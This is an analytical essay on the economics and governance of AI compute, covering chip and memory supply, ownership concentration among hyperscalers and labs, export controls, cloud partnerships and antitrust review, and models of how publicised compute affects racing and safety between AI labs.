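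Manufacturers have good reasons not to build everything customers ask for. A buyer who fears a shortage may order more than it needs, and two labs competing for the same customer may both order chips to serve it. Wei believes that each customer is honest about its own plans but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. This caution keeps prices high but reduces the risk of a later glut.

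A rough comparison suggests that most of the new money still buys additional compute. If the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, as the New York Times article estimated, it grows about 2.5-fold a year. The five hyperscalers' quarterly spending grew about 2.2-fold over the past year. Together, these figures imply that a dollar bought about 16% more computing power than a year earlier, even though memory became more expensive. This estimate could easily be wrong, because some of the spending is on chips and buildings that are not yet in use. The gain would probably have been larger without the shortage, because chip designs improved.

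### Rival chips

Labs and hyperscalers are also turning to alternatives to Nvidia. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reported in April that Google would supply its TPUs to some customers. Google's TPU business is already large, as Anthropic's leases show, and leading labs also use Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs. Meta is installing more than a gigawatt of chips it designed with Broadcom.

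These chips make it harder for Nvidia to raise prices, but they add less to total supply than their sales suggest. TSMC makes almost all of the leading designs, and Wei told analysts that it was working with customers to divide its wafers between different kinds of processor. Like Nvidia's chips, the rival chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If memory limits the industry to 5 million chips, Google can sell another million TPUs only if somebody else sells about a million fewer GPUs. Competition can then lower chip designers' margins without affecting those of the memory makers.

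Even if chips become more expensive, a customer who buys answers from an AI model may pay less. Nvidia claimed in November 2025 that its Blackwell chips did ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. According to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expected computing to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but expected Meta's total cost of serving its users to rise. If a chip's rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour while better software gets four times as many answers from each hour, the cost per answer falls by 62%.

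### Idle chips, hoarding and duplicated work

Companies don't always use their chips efficiently. A chip that runs an AI model usually serves many requests at once, in a batch. One very long request can take up memory that would have held many short ones, which then have to wait. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Microsoft. When the system assigned requests to machines in rotation, the first word of the response to a typical request took almost six times as long to arrive as it would have on an otherwise idle machine.

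Companies usually respond to such delays by buying more GPUs. The researchers instead sorted requests by length and sent each group to separate machines. During one busy hour in one region, the machines for short requests could handle batches 14 times as large as the machines for long ones, and the service needed about half as many GPUs in total. Other services may gain less, and Microsoft's rivals may already do something similar. But the result shows that a company can sometimes double its useful capacity without more chips, which matters most when chips are unavailable.

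Hoarding would be a more deliberate form of waste. In the fixed-supply contest with a $400 billion prize, keeping one chip from an equal rival is worth $50,000 to a lab, even if the chip sits unused. But the owner of an idle H100 forgoes about $26,000 a year in rent at $3 an hour. Owners of spare capacity seem to prefer the rent. According to CNA's *Meta narrows annual capex forecast as AI buildout grows* (2026), Meta was in talks in July 2026 to lease Anthropic up to $10 billion of computing power over two years. SpaceXAI already rents capacity to Anthropic. Buyers may still be hoarding future supply by signing long contracts for more memory than they will need, which would be much harder to detect.

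High prices move chips from owners with little use for them to buyers who will pay more. But labs are willing to pay more partly because chips help them take customers from rivals, which doesn't benefit the public. The buyers they displace may have had better uses for the components. TSMC reported in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer electronics and other price-sensitive markets.

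Labs also duplicate each other's work. If five labs each spend $2 billion on training similar models, they spend $8 billion more than it would take to train one model for everyone. Some of that $8 billion buys competition, since a lab with the only good model could charge far more for it. Different labs also try different methods, and as in Loury's patent race, parallel attempts make an early success more likely. Repeating a rival's failed experiments is harder to defend, but labs can't avoid it while they keep their results secret.

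### The "useful bubble"

Even if investors lose their money, the public may benefit from the infrastructure they funded. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls this a "useful bubble", according to Mint. Railway investors in the 19th century and internet investors in the 1990s spent too much, but their money built important infrastructure quickly. Later users could buy cheap transport or data capacity from companies that had acquired the assets for much less than they had cost to build.

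The main objection is that chips age much faster than railway track or fibre-optic cable. If investors spent $1 trillion on data centres in the proportions that Bernstein estimated in June, about $680 billion would go to racks of computing equipment and $320 billion to land, buildings and power equipment. If the racks last six years and lose value evenly, they would be worth $340 billion after three years and nothing after six. New users would therefore have to take up surplus chips within a few years. Short-lived equipment may also be a growing share of spending. It made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier.

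Old chips have stayed useful longer than many critics expected. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of exaggerating how long their equipment would last, but A100s from 2020 cost slightly more to rent in October 2026 than in January. People still buy even the V100, which is almost ten years old. But these rents, like Oracle's contract renewals, are the result of a shortage, so they don't show how well old chips would hold their value in the glut that would follow a bubble.

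The argument that a bubble can be useful is therefore stronger for factories, power lines and buildings than for chips. TSMC's new plants could make processors for phones, cars or a later generation of AI long after today's GPUs have been scrapped. The plants would survive a crash, but TSMC and the memory makers would probably stop building more for several years.

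## Who ends up holding the compute

While chips are scarce, a lab's prospects depend on which companies hold the existing ones. A company can hold compute by owning it, using it or controlling who gets it next. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Anthropic decides what the chips compute during the rental, but SpaceX, xAI's parent company, owns the data centre and keeps much of the control because it can end the rental at short notice.

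A long lease shifts control of the chips to the company renting them. The owner of the TPUs that Anthropic leases for five years can't move them to a better-paying customer in the second year. Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to a technology company even when outside investors or a special-purpose vehicle own part of them, because it is meant to track strategic power rather than ownership on a balance sheet.

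### Who owns the chips

Google owns the most AI computing power. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the other hyperscalers.

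Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the owners' squared percentage shares. The index is 10,000 with a single owner and 1,000 with ten equal owners.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0m | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4m | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5m | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3m | 11.5% | 132 |
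| Oracle | 1.0m | 5% | 25 |
| Everyone else | 5.8m | 29% | 0 to 141 |
| Total | 20m | 100% | about 1,230 to 1,370 |

Nobody has a full list of the other owners. If they were all tiny, they would add almost nothing to the index. If they were as large as Oracle, five would hold 5% each and a sixth would hold the remaining 4%, which would add 141 points. The total score is equivalent to that of seven or eight owners of equal size. American authorities regard a score between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderate concentration and anything above that as high.

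These are estimates, and Google's TPUs alone could amount to anywhere from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents. If the world total stays the same, that uncertainty changes the index by about 200 points at most, so "moderate" is a fair description across the range. But concentration has been rising, and Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

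The shares may have changed a lot since then. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Google won't own all of these TPUs, because Anthropic now leases some of Broadcom's TPUs through financing vehicles.

### Who uses them

The ranking changes when Epoch AI counts the compute each lab uses for research, training and inference.

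| Lab, December 2025 | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25–2.19m | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01–2.55m | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84–1.72m | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61–1.64m | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55–0.70m | 10% |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other lab while owning almost none. Google owned about three times as much as DeepMind used, because roughly half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud division and some of the rest went to services such as search. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram.

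Compute was spread fairly evenly among these five labs. The concentration index calculated for them alone is about 2,220, which counts as high, but five equal labs would score 2,000. Together they used only about 38% of the 16 million H100 equivalents then running. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies, image and video models, scientific work and other uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 18% of the running total of AI compute, but their share may not stay that small. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* calculates that if two labs start with 20% and grow a third faster than the industry, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, few chips would be left to take from other users, and the labs could grow only as fast as chip production.

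Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two labs to control most of the available compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and that the two labs will account for half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so they soon provide more computing power than all the older ones. But taking half of the new chips can't give the two labs more than half of the total, so the forecast works only if their share of new capacity keeps rising in 2028.

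### Whether a lead feeds on itself

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how an advantage in compute can accumulate. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of compute. Investors can speed this up by paying for the compute before the revenue arrives.

Even if all of this is true, the leader might not pull away, because its rivals benefit from the same process. Suppose a lab's compute next year is proportional to its compute this year raised to a power, b. If b is 1, a lab with twice its rival's compute keeps that lead. If b is 1.2, it has 2.3 times its rival's compute after one year and 2.7 times after two. If b is 0.8, the ratio falls to 1.7 and then 1.6. Diminishing returns to training compute push b down, while customers who all want the best model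 push it up.

Anthropic's rise fits the argument that better models bring money and money brings compute, but not the usual conclusion, because Anthropic started behind OpenAI. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI's relative lead held steady. Then Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, its compute spending had reached about 80% of OpenAI's average quarterly budget for that year.

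xAI tested whether money alone is enough. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, years after its main rivals, and by the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s and had briefly had one of the best models. Customers didn't follow. In early 2026 its revenue was less than 5% of OpenAI's, according to Bug's *OpenAI i Anthropic grade duopol povijesnom brzinom*. SpaceX has since found that its rivals will pay far more for its chips than customers pay for its models. Anthropic agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, Hindustan Times reports, and Google about $900 million a month for some 110,000 GPUs, roughly twice the spot price by Dwarkesh Patel's estimate. A late entrant with enough capital could evidently build a large stock of compute, but much of it ended up with labs that had more use for it.

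Meta funds its AI lab with advertising revenue, so the lab's budget doesn't depend on its success. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used in 2025, yet it still became a huge customer of Anthropic before it began steering staff towards its own tools. Big Technology calls Meta's Muse a good product built on models inferior to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A lab that depended on its own revenue would struggle to raise money after such results. Meta can keep trying for as long as its advertising business stays profitable, so a rich company won't quickly drop out of the race because its models fail.

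### Chinese labs and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, first the H800 and later the H20, but the government then tightened its rules to cover them. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200.

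Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100 equivalents, which was less than Anthropic alone was using. Their share had been falling. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If they were all H100s, they would raise the total by roughly a tenth, which helps individual labs but doesn't close the national gap.

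The gap in ability is much smaller than the gap in compute. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Nvidia's shareholders in January 2025, was built on a base model trained on about 2,000 H800 chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In tests of hacking skill, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October.

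This counts against the claim that a lab needs the most compute to build a strong model, though some of the catching up may be imitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese labs of training on their models' answers. The link between model quality and revenue looks stronger. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so being a few months behind seems to cost a lot of revenue. Part of that difference must come from lower prices, free downloads and foreign customers' distrust, which also make it hard to know how much more compute Chinese labs would buy if the export controls ended.

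These cases suggest that compute moves towards the labs with the most paying customers, which are not always the labs with the most chips. This still concentrates compute, but today's ranking by compute is a poor guide to which labs will lead in three years.

### Suppliers that are also investors, distributors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, sell its models to their cloud customers and develop competing models. They also buy Claude for their own use. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

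The distribution role has grown fastest. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two companies kept about 16% of these sales in 2025. At that rate, if a business buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps about $16. Anthropic spends part of the remaining $84 on compute, some of it rented from Amazon. Amazon is also a shareholder, so it benefits if the sale raises Anthropic's value.

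These payments give Amazon a strong reason to keep supplying Anthropic, and Google could lose more than $110 billion of contracted revenue if it stopped. Both would have less reason to supply Anthropic if their own models became good enough to replace Claude. Microsoft has already said that it wants a replacement. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called Anthropic extremely expensive and said the goal was to reduce and eventually eliminate Microsoft's payments to it (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

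The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which an ordinary rival wouldn't know. According to the prospectus, this could influence how they allocate compute and how hard they try to sell Claude. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of the money that customers owed Anthropic.

Sales through partners complicate comparisons between labs too. Anthropic counts the customer's full $100 as revenue and records the partner's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The partners' fees came to $351 million in 2025, or just under 8% of revenue. OpenAI's complaint has some merit, but subtracting the fees wouldn't change which lab earns more. Taking 8% off the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in July 2026 would leave about $60 billion, compared with about $40 billion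 for OpenAI.

### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described the terms a year later. By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

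The cloud companies received shares in the labs and rights to part of their revenue. They also got, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, some control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and in return got discounted compute and other benefits. Some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies, and the partners planned to design chips together. The staff didn't say which terms belonged to which partnership, because they had to protect trade secrets.

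The FTC staff thought these terms might lead cloud companies to withhold compute from labs other than their partners, make it costly for labs to change suppliers, and give cloud companies information they could use to build competing models. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in the agency's announcement that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need.

Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the staff's findings but told readers to skip the section on possible harms or treat it with great scepticism (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025, joined by Melissa Holyoak). He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. He also wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to weaken a threat to themselves. Ferguson became the FTC's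 chair three days later.

Other authorities let the partnerships stand. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its reviews of all three without a full investigation, ending with Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The same month, in its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped its request that the court make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. But in September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app.

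The British authority let Amazon's investment pass in 2024 partly because Anthropic's sales in Britain were too small to qualify for review. Those sales are almost certainly large enough now, so a new stake could face review.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest customers, have so far been less locked in to one supplier than feared. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft but has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic rents from all three of the largest clouds. A small lab without their bargaining power may find it much harder to leave a supplier. As the analyst Carmi Levy told Network World, the largest owners of compute can influence prices, terms and availability for customers who have no alternative.

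### What cheaper compute does to the gap

Better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training a model of a given quality. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford a model that only the leaders could build before (the access effect), and the leaders can build a better model with the same budget (the performance effect).

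Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year. A company with $100 million can train an equally good model after about 1.3 years, and a university with $1 million can do so after about 3.9 years. But by then, $1 billion buys the original lab a thousand times as much effective compute as it did at the start, so the lab still has a thousand times as much as the university. If the lab also spends more each year, its lead grows.

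Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors will usually be the first to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones, and that these abilities will later spread. The delay gives governments and companies time to prepare defences. Open-weight models can shorten it drastically, because somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't have to pay for training.

Governments can also make compute cheaper with subsidies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market in which one company owns a general AI model and two competing firms adapt it for a specialized product, such as a legal assistant. The two firms pay to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and pay again each time they use it.

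In this model, compute subsidies help consumers only when compute or data preparation is already fairly cheap. When these costs are high, measures that make the two firms compete harder on price help consumers. When costs are low, these measures can hurt consumers, because they reduce what each firm earns from a better product and so weaken its reason to pay for fine-tuning. Measures that promote competition on quality, such as rules against misleading claims, help consumers at any cost level.

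If that is right, it is a poor time to subsidize compute when a shortage is driving up rents, and subsidies should become more useful as chips get cheaper. But the model has only one supplier of general AI models, so it can't show whether a subsidy would help a second supplier enter, which is often the reason governments give for subsidies.

Existing subsidies are small compared with the labs' budgets. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to companies that offer large AI models. At September 2026 rental prices for H100 servers in eastern China, that would be enough to rent just under 100 servers, or fewer than 800 chips.

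### Universities and outside safety researchers

A university group with little compute can study small models or more efficient methods, but it may be unable to reproduce or challenge a lab's claims about its largest models. Marciniak argues that academics need only enough compute to test claims, find risks and develop alternatives without depending on the companies they are evaluating. Free cloud credits help, but they can steer researchers towards topics that suit the donor's platform.

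Public programmes have narrowed this gap only slightly. The American National AI Research Resource, a pilot since January 2024, gives academics computing time, some of which companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The European Union plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. These would be much larger, but the labs will also have grown a great deal by the time the gigafactories open.

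Safety research doesn't always need that much compute. Testing a finished model takes far less than training one, and researchers can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model that is only months behind the best. For work on the newest closed models, permission is often harder to get than chips. For example, a public supercomputer would not have given outsiders the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Compute matters more for experiments on how training methods affect model safety, because researchers may have to repeat the training many times on models of a realistic size.

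### Coordination and accountability

Concentration could make it easier for labs to agree on safety measures. An agreement among five labs requires trust between 10 pairs of rivals, while one among 20 labs requires it between 190. A government can also inspect a few huge data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. The five hyperscalers could in principle enforce a rule on every lab that rents from them.

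Such a rule would still leave a lot of computing power uncovered. Owners outside the five hyperscalers had 5.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times what OpenAI used. Those chips are scattered among many companies, so a lab would struggle to gather enough for the largest training runs. But Chinese companies alone owned nearly as much as Anthropic used, and an agreement among American companies would not bind them.

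The hyperscalers would also have conflicts of interest as enforcers. If Amazon cut off Anthropic over a safety concern, it would lose rent, sales fees and part of the value of its stake in Anthropic. People might reasonably suspect Amazon of trying to help Anthropic or its own models if it cut off a lab in which it had no stake.

Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's contracts and technical choices determine conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can't easily negotiate. He sees the greatest danger where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and can't be effectively reviewed. Compute for frontier AI already comes close to fitting this description. A handful of executives can decide which lab gets the next gigawatt of computing capacity, and outsiders learned many of the terms of Anthropic's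 contracts only because the company wanted to sell shares to the public.

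## Compute as a public score

On 8 April 2026, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI wrote that it was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) and *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* (Ghaffary) report the figures for other years.

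| | OpenAI | Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| End of 2026 | no figure | 3–4 GW |
| 2027 | "low-double-digit range" | 7–8 GW |
| 2030 | about 30 GW | no figure |

The figures of 30 gigawatts for OpenAI and seven or eight for Anthropic are for dates three years apart, so they don't show a four-to-one lead. In 2025 OpenAI had 36% more capacity than Anthropic. If "low-double-digit" means 10 to 13 gigawatts, OpenAI would have 25% to 86% more in 2027. OpenAI described its lead as widening, which is true in gigawatts, but the ratio might hardly change. The estimates for Anthropic also soon became outdated. By September it had secured 16 to 17 gigawatts, though for delivery over several years.

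Anthropic did not dispute the numbers. It referred Bloomberg to an earlier statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about "our disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained the previous December that some companies were "YOLO-ing" (from "you only live once"). OpenAI answered in the memo that Anthropic's caution now looked like a failure to see how fast demand would arrive. OpenAI had a point, since Anthropic was rationing access to Claude that spring, but Anthropic later overtook it in revenue.

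Most of the 30 gigawatts did not exist in any form. OpenAI had identified a little over 8, and a source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 might come from, leaving about 8 unaccounted for. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, years early. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that these gigawatts were signed contracts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts running at the end of 2025. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* found the boast a bit sad when builders were reportedly delaying or cancelling about half of the data centres due to open in the United States.

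### Five ways to keep score

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | How easily a lab can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced gigawatts | ambition | funding, delays, options the lab may drop | very easily, since a target costs nothing |
| Operating gigawatts | power available now | the age of the chips, idle time | with some difficulty, because landlords and utilities also know the figure |
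| Chips, in H100 equivalents | peak arithmetic speed | memory, networking, how well the lab uses them | moderately, by quoting speeds from specification sheets |
| Dollars | what the lab has spent or promised | price changes, exit clauses | easily for promises, hardly at all in audited accounts |
| Training operations | the size of one model's training | algorithms, data, experiments, service to customers | easily, because labs keep the records, though regulation gives them a reason to understate |

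A deal can turn out much smaller than its announced size. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes an agreement for Anthropic to buy "up to" 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips while AMD invests "up to" $5 billion, and headlines can omit both qualifiers. Figures for operating gigawatts also depend on what is counted. Bernstein estimates that racks use 78% of a site's electricity, so a lab that counts total site power will report 28% more than one that counts only the racks.

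Gigawatts also understate growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, a ninefold increase, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, or about sixteenfold in total. Chip counts correct for this, but they are not always independent evidence. Epoch AI bases its estimate of OpenAI's chip count on the power figures OpenAI disclosed, so the estimate can't confirm those figures.

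Training operations describe a model, while the other measures describe a company. An H100 can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 hours, or a third of one percent of a year's compute. A lab could train a much larger model without adding chips, and it could also double its fleet without training a larger model.

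### Why labs publicise their compute

Labs usually guard commercial secrets, yet they advertise how much compute they have or expect. OpenAI's memo went out just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model than its earlier ones, and while both companies were moving towards stock market listings (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI needed investors to believe that its larger supply of chips mattered more than a rival's better model.

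OpenAI had laid the groundwork in January with a post by its finance chief, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that OpenAI compared its computing capacity with its revenue: 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. The ratio stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt, but three years of growth can't show that compute produced the revenue, because revenue also pays for compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in a few months, far faster than the company could have added gigawatts.

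Michael Spence, who also studied how firms can use spare capacity to deter new competitors, explained when people should believe a claim about one's own quality. *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can't observe an applicant's ability. A degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people can earn it with less effort or money than others. A signal is credible if weak candidates would lose more than they gained by copying it.

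A compute contract can show investors that a lab has a strong model. Suppose renting a gigawatt costs $13 billion a year, and a lab with a strong model expects to earn $12 billion from it, while a lab with a weak model expects $5 billion. If impressing investors by signing the contract is worth $3 billion to either lab, the strong lab gains $2 billion by signing and the weak one loses $5 billion. Investors who see the contract can therefore infer that the lab's model is strong.

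OpenAI's 30-gigawatt target fails this test, since any lab could have announced it. A letter of intent also fails, as Nvidia's unfulfilled plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI showed. Signed contracts do better, but a lab that is likely to go bankrupt if its model fails won't expect to pay the later years' rent in that case, so the contract costs it less than the headline figure. A supplier's guarantee, like Nvidia's in Ohio, moves more of the loss to the supplier, which makes the contract better evidence of what the supplier believes than of what the lab believes.

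Even a very expensive signal, such as xAI's chips, may show only confidence. An investor who had treated those chips as proof of a strong business would have been wrong, because xAI went on to attract few customers.

Publicity can also make the measure less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. When nobody rewarded labs for gigawatts, a lab with many gigawatts probably had many customers or a large research programme. Once investors do, a lab has reason to sign for sites it may not need, count options as capacity and choose the broadest definition of power.

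A lab with less computing power than its rivals can promote its efficiency instead. In November 2026 a slide circulated that apparently came from Anthropic's presentation to investors. It showed the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining rising steeply from July 2024 to October 2026. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that a multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the compute. But Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that the vertical axis had no numbers and that a footnote described the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee called it routine legal language. Either way, without numbers on the axis, outsiders can't tell whether training became twice or a hundred times as efficient.

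### When knowing the score is dangerous

Rival labs read the same figures as investors. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model of a race to build a transformative AI to study how such knowledge about rivals affects safety.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first. The AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team is just as happy for a rival to win, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as disaster.

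The danger depends on what the teams know. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (n × e), or 1 if that is lower. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Two teams that discover they are level therefore give up nearly all their safety.

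With μ = 2, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely here when teams know more, when there are more teams, and when there is more enmity between them. But the order of the last two columns can reverse. With two teams, e = 0.5 and a much narrower range of capability (μ = 0.5), disaster is less likely when everything is public (67%) than when each team knows only its own strength (78%).

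These results are stark partly because of the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, relaxes that assumption. In its model, the leading team is more likely to win but not certain to, and the race's "decisiveness" determines how much a small lead improves a team's chances. The paper compares the same three states of knowledge and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals has two opposite effects. Teams that learn they are close compete harder and take more risk, while teams that learn they are far apart can relax, because the leader is safe and the follower has little to gain by cutting corners. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is.

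Emery-Xu and colleagues' version seems closer to today's AI industry, which has no single winner. But in both models, teams know either nothing about a rival's capability or its exact level, whereas compute gives them a rough estimate. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the 36% lead in gigawatts that OpenAI reported for 2025 is worth about two months of algorithmic progress. A rival that saw only the gigawatts could not have told who was ahead, but it would have learned that the race was close, which is dangerous information in both models.

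Exaggeration can make this worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a true lead of 0.6 would choose 60% safety under full enmity. If the second team's inflated announcements persuade the leader that its lead is only 0.2, it will cut safety to 20% to stay ahead, although its true lead is still 0.6. A leader that exaggerates its own lead does less harm and may discourage others from racing.

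Neither model lets teams buy capability, though labs routinely buy compute. In a Tullock contest, a lab's response to a rival's larger budget depends on whether the lab is ahead or behind, so OpenAI's memo might have led Anthropic to spend more, spend less, or change nothing. Anthropic signed very large contracts over the following months, but it was also short of chips for paying customers, so the contracts are not evidence that it was responding to the memo.

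### What outsiders gain from seeing it

There is also a good case for making compute more visible, set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. Large-scale compute is easier to govern than data or ideas because it takes up land, draws a great deal of power and comes from a handful of suppliers. It is also easy to count, and a supplier or government can withhold it. Governments could use these properties to see who can train large models, steer chips towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. The paper also warns that such powers can invade privacy and concentrate control, and that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

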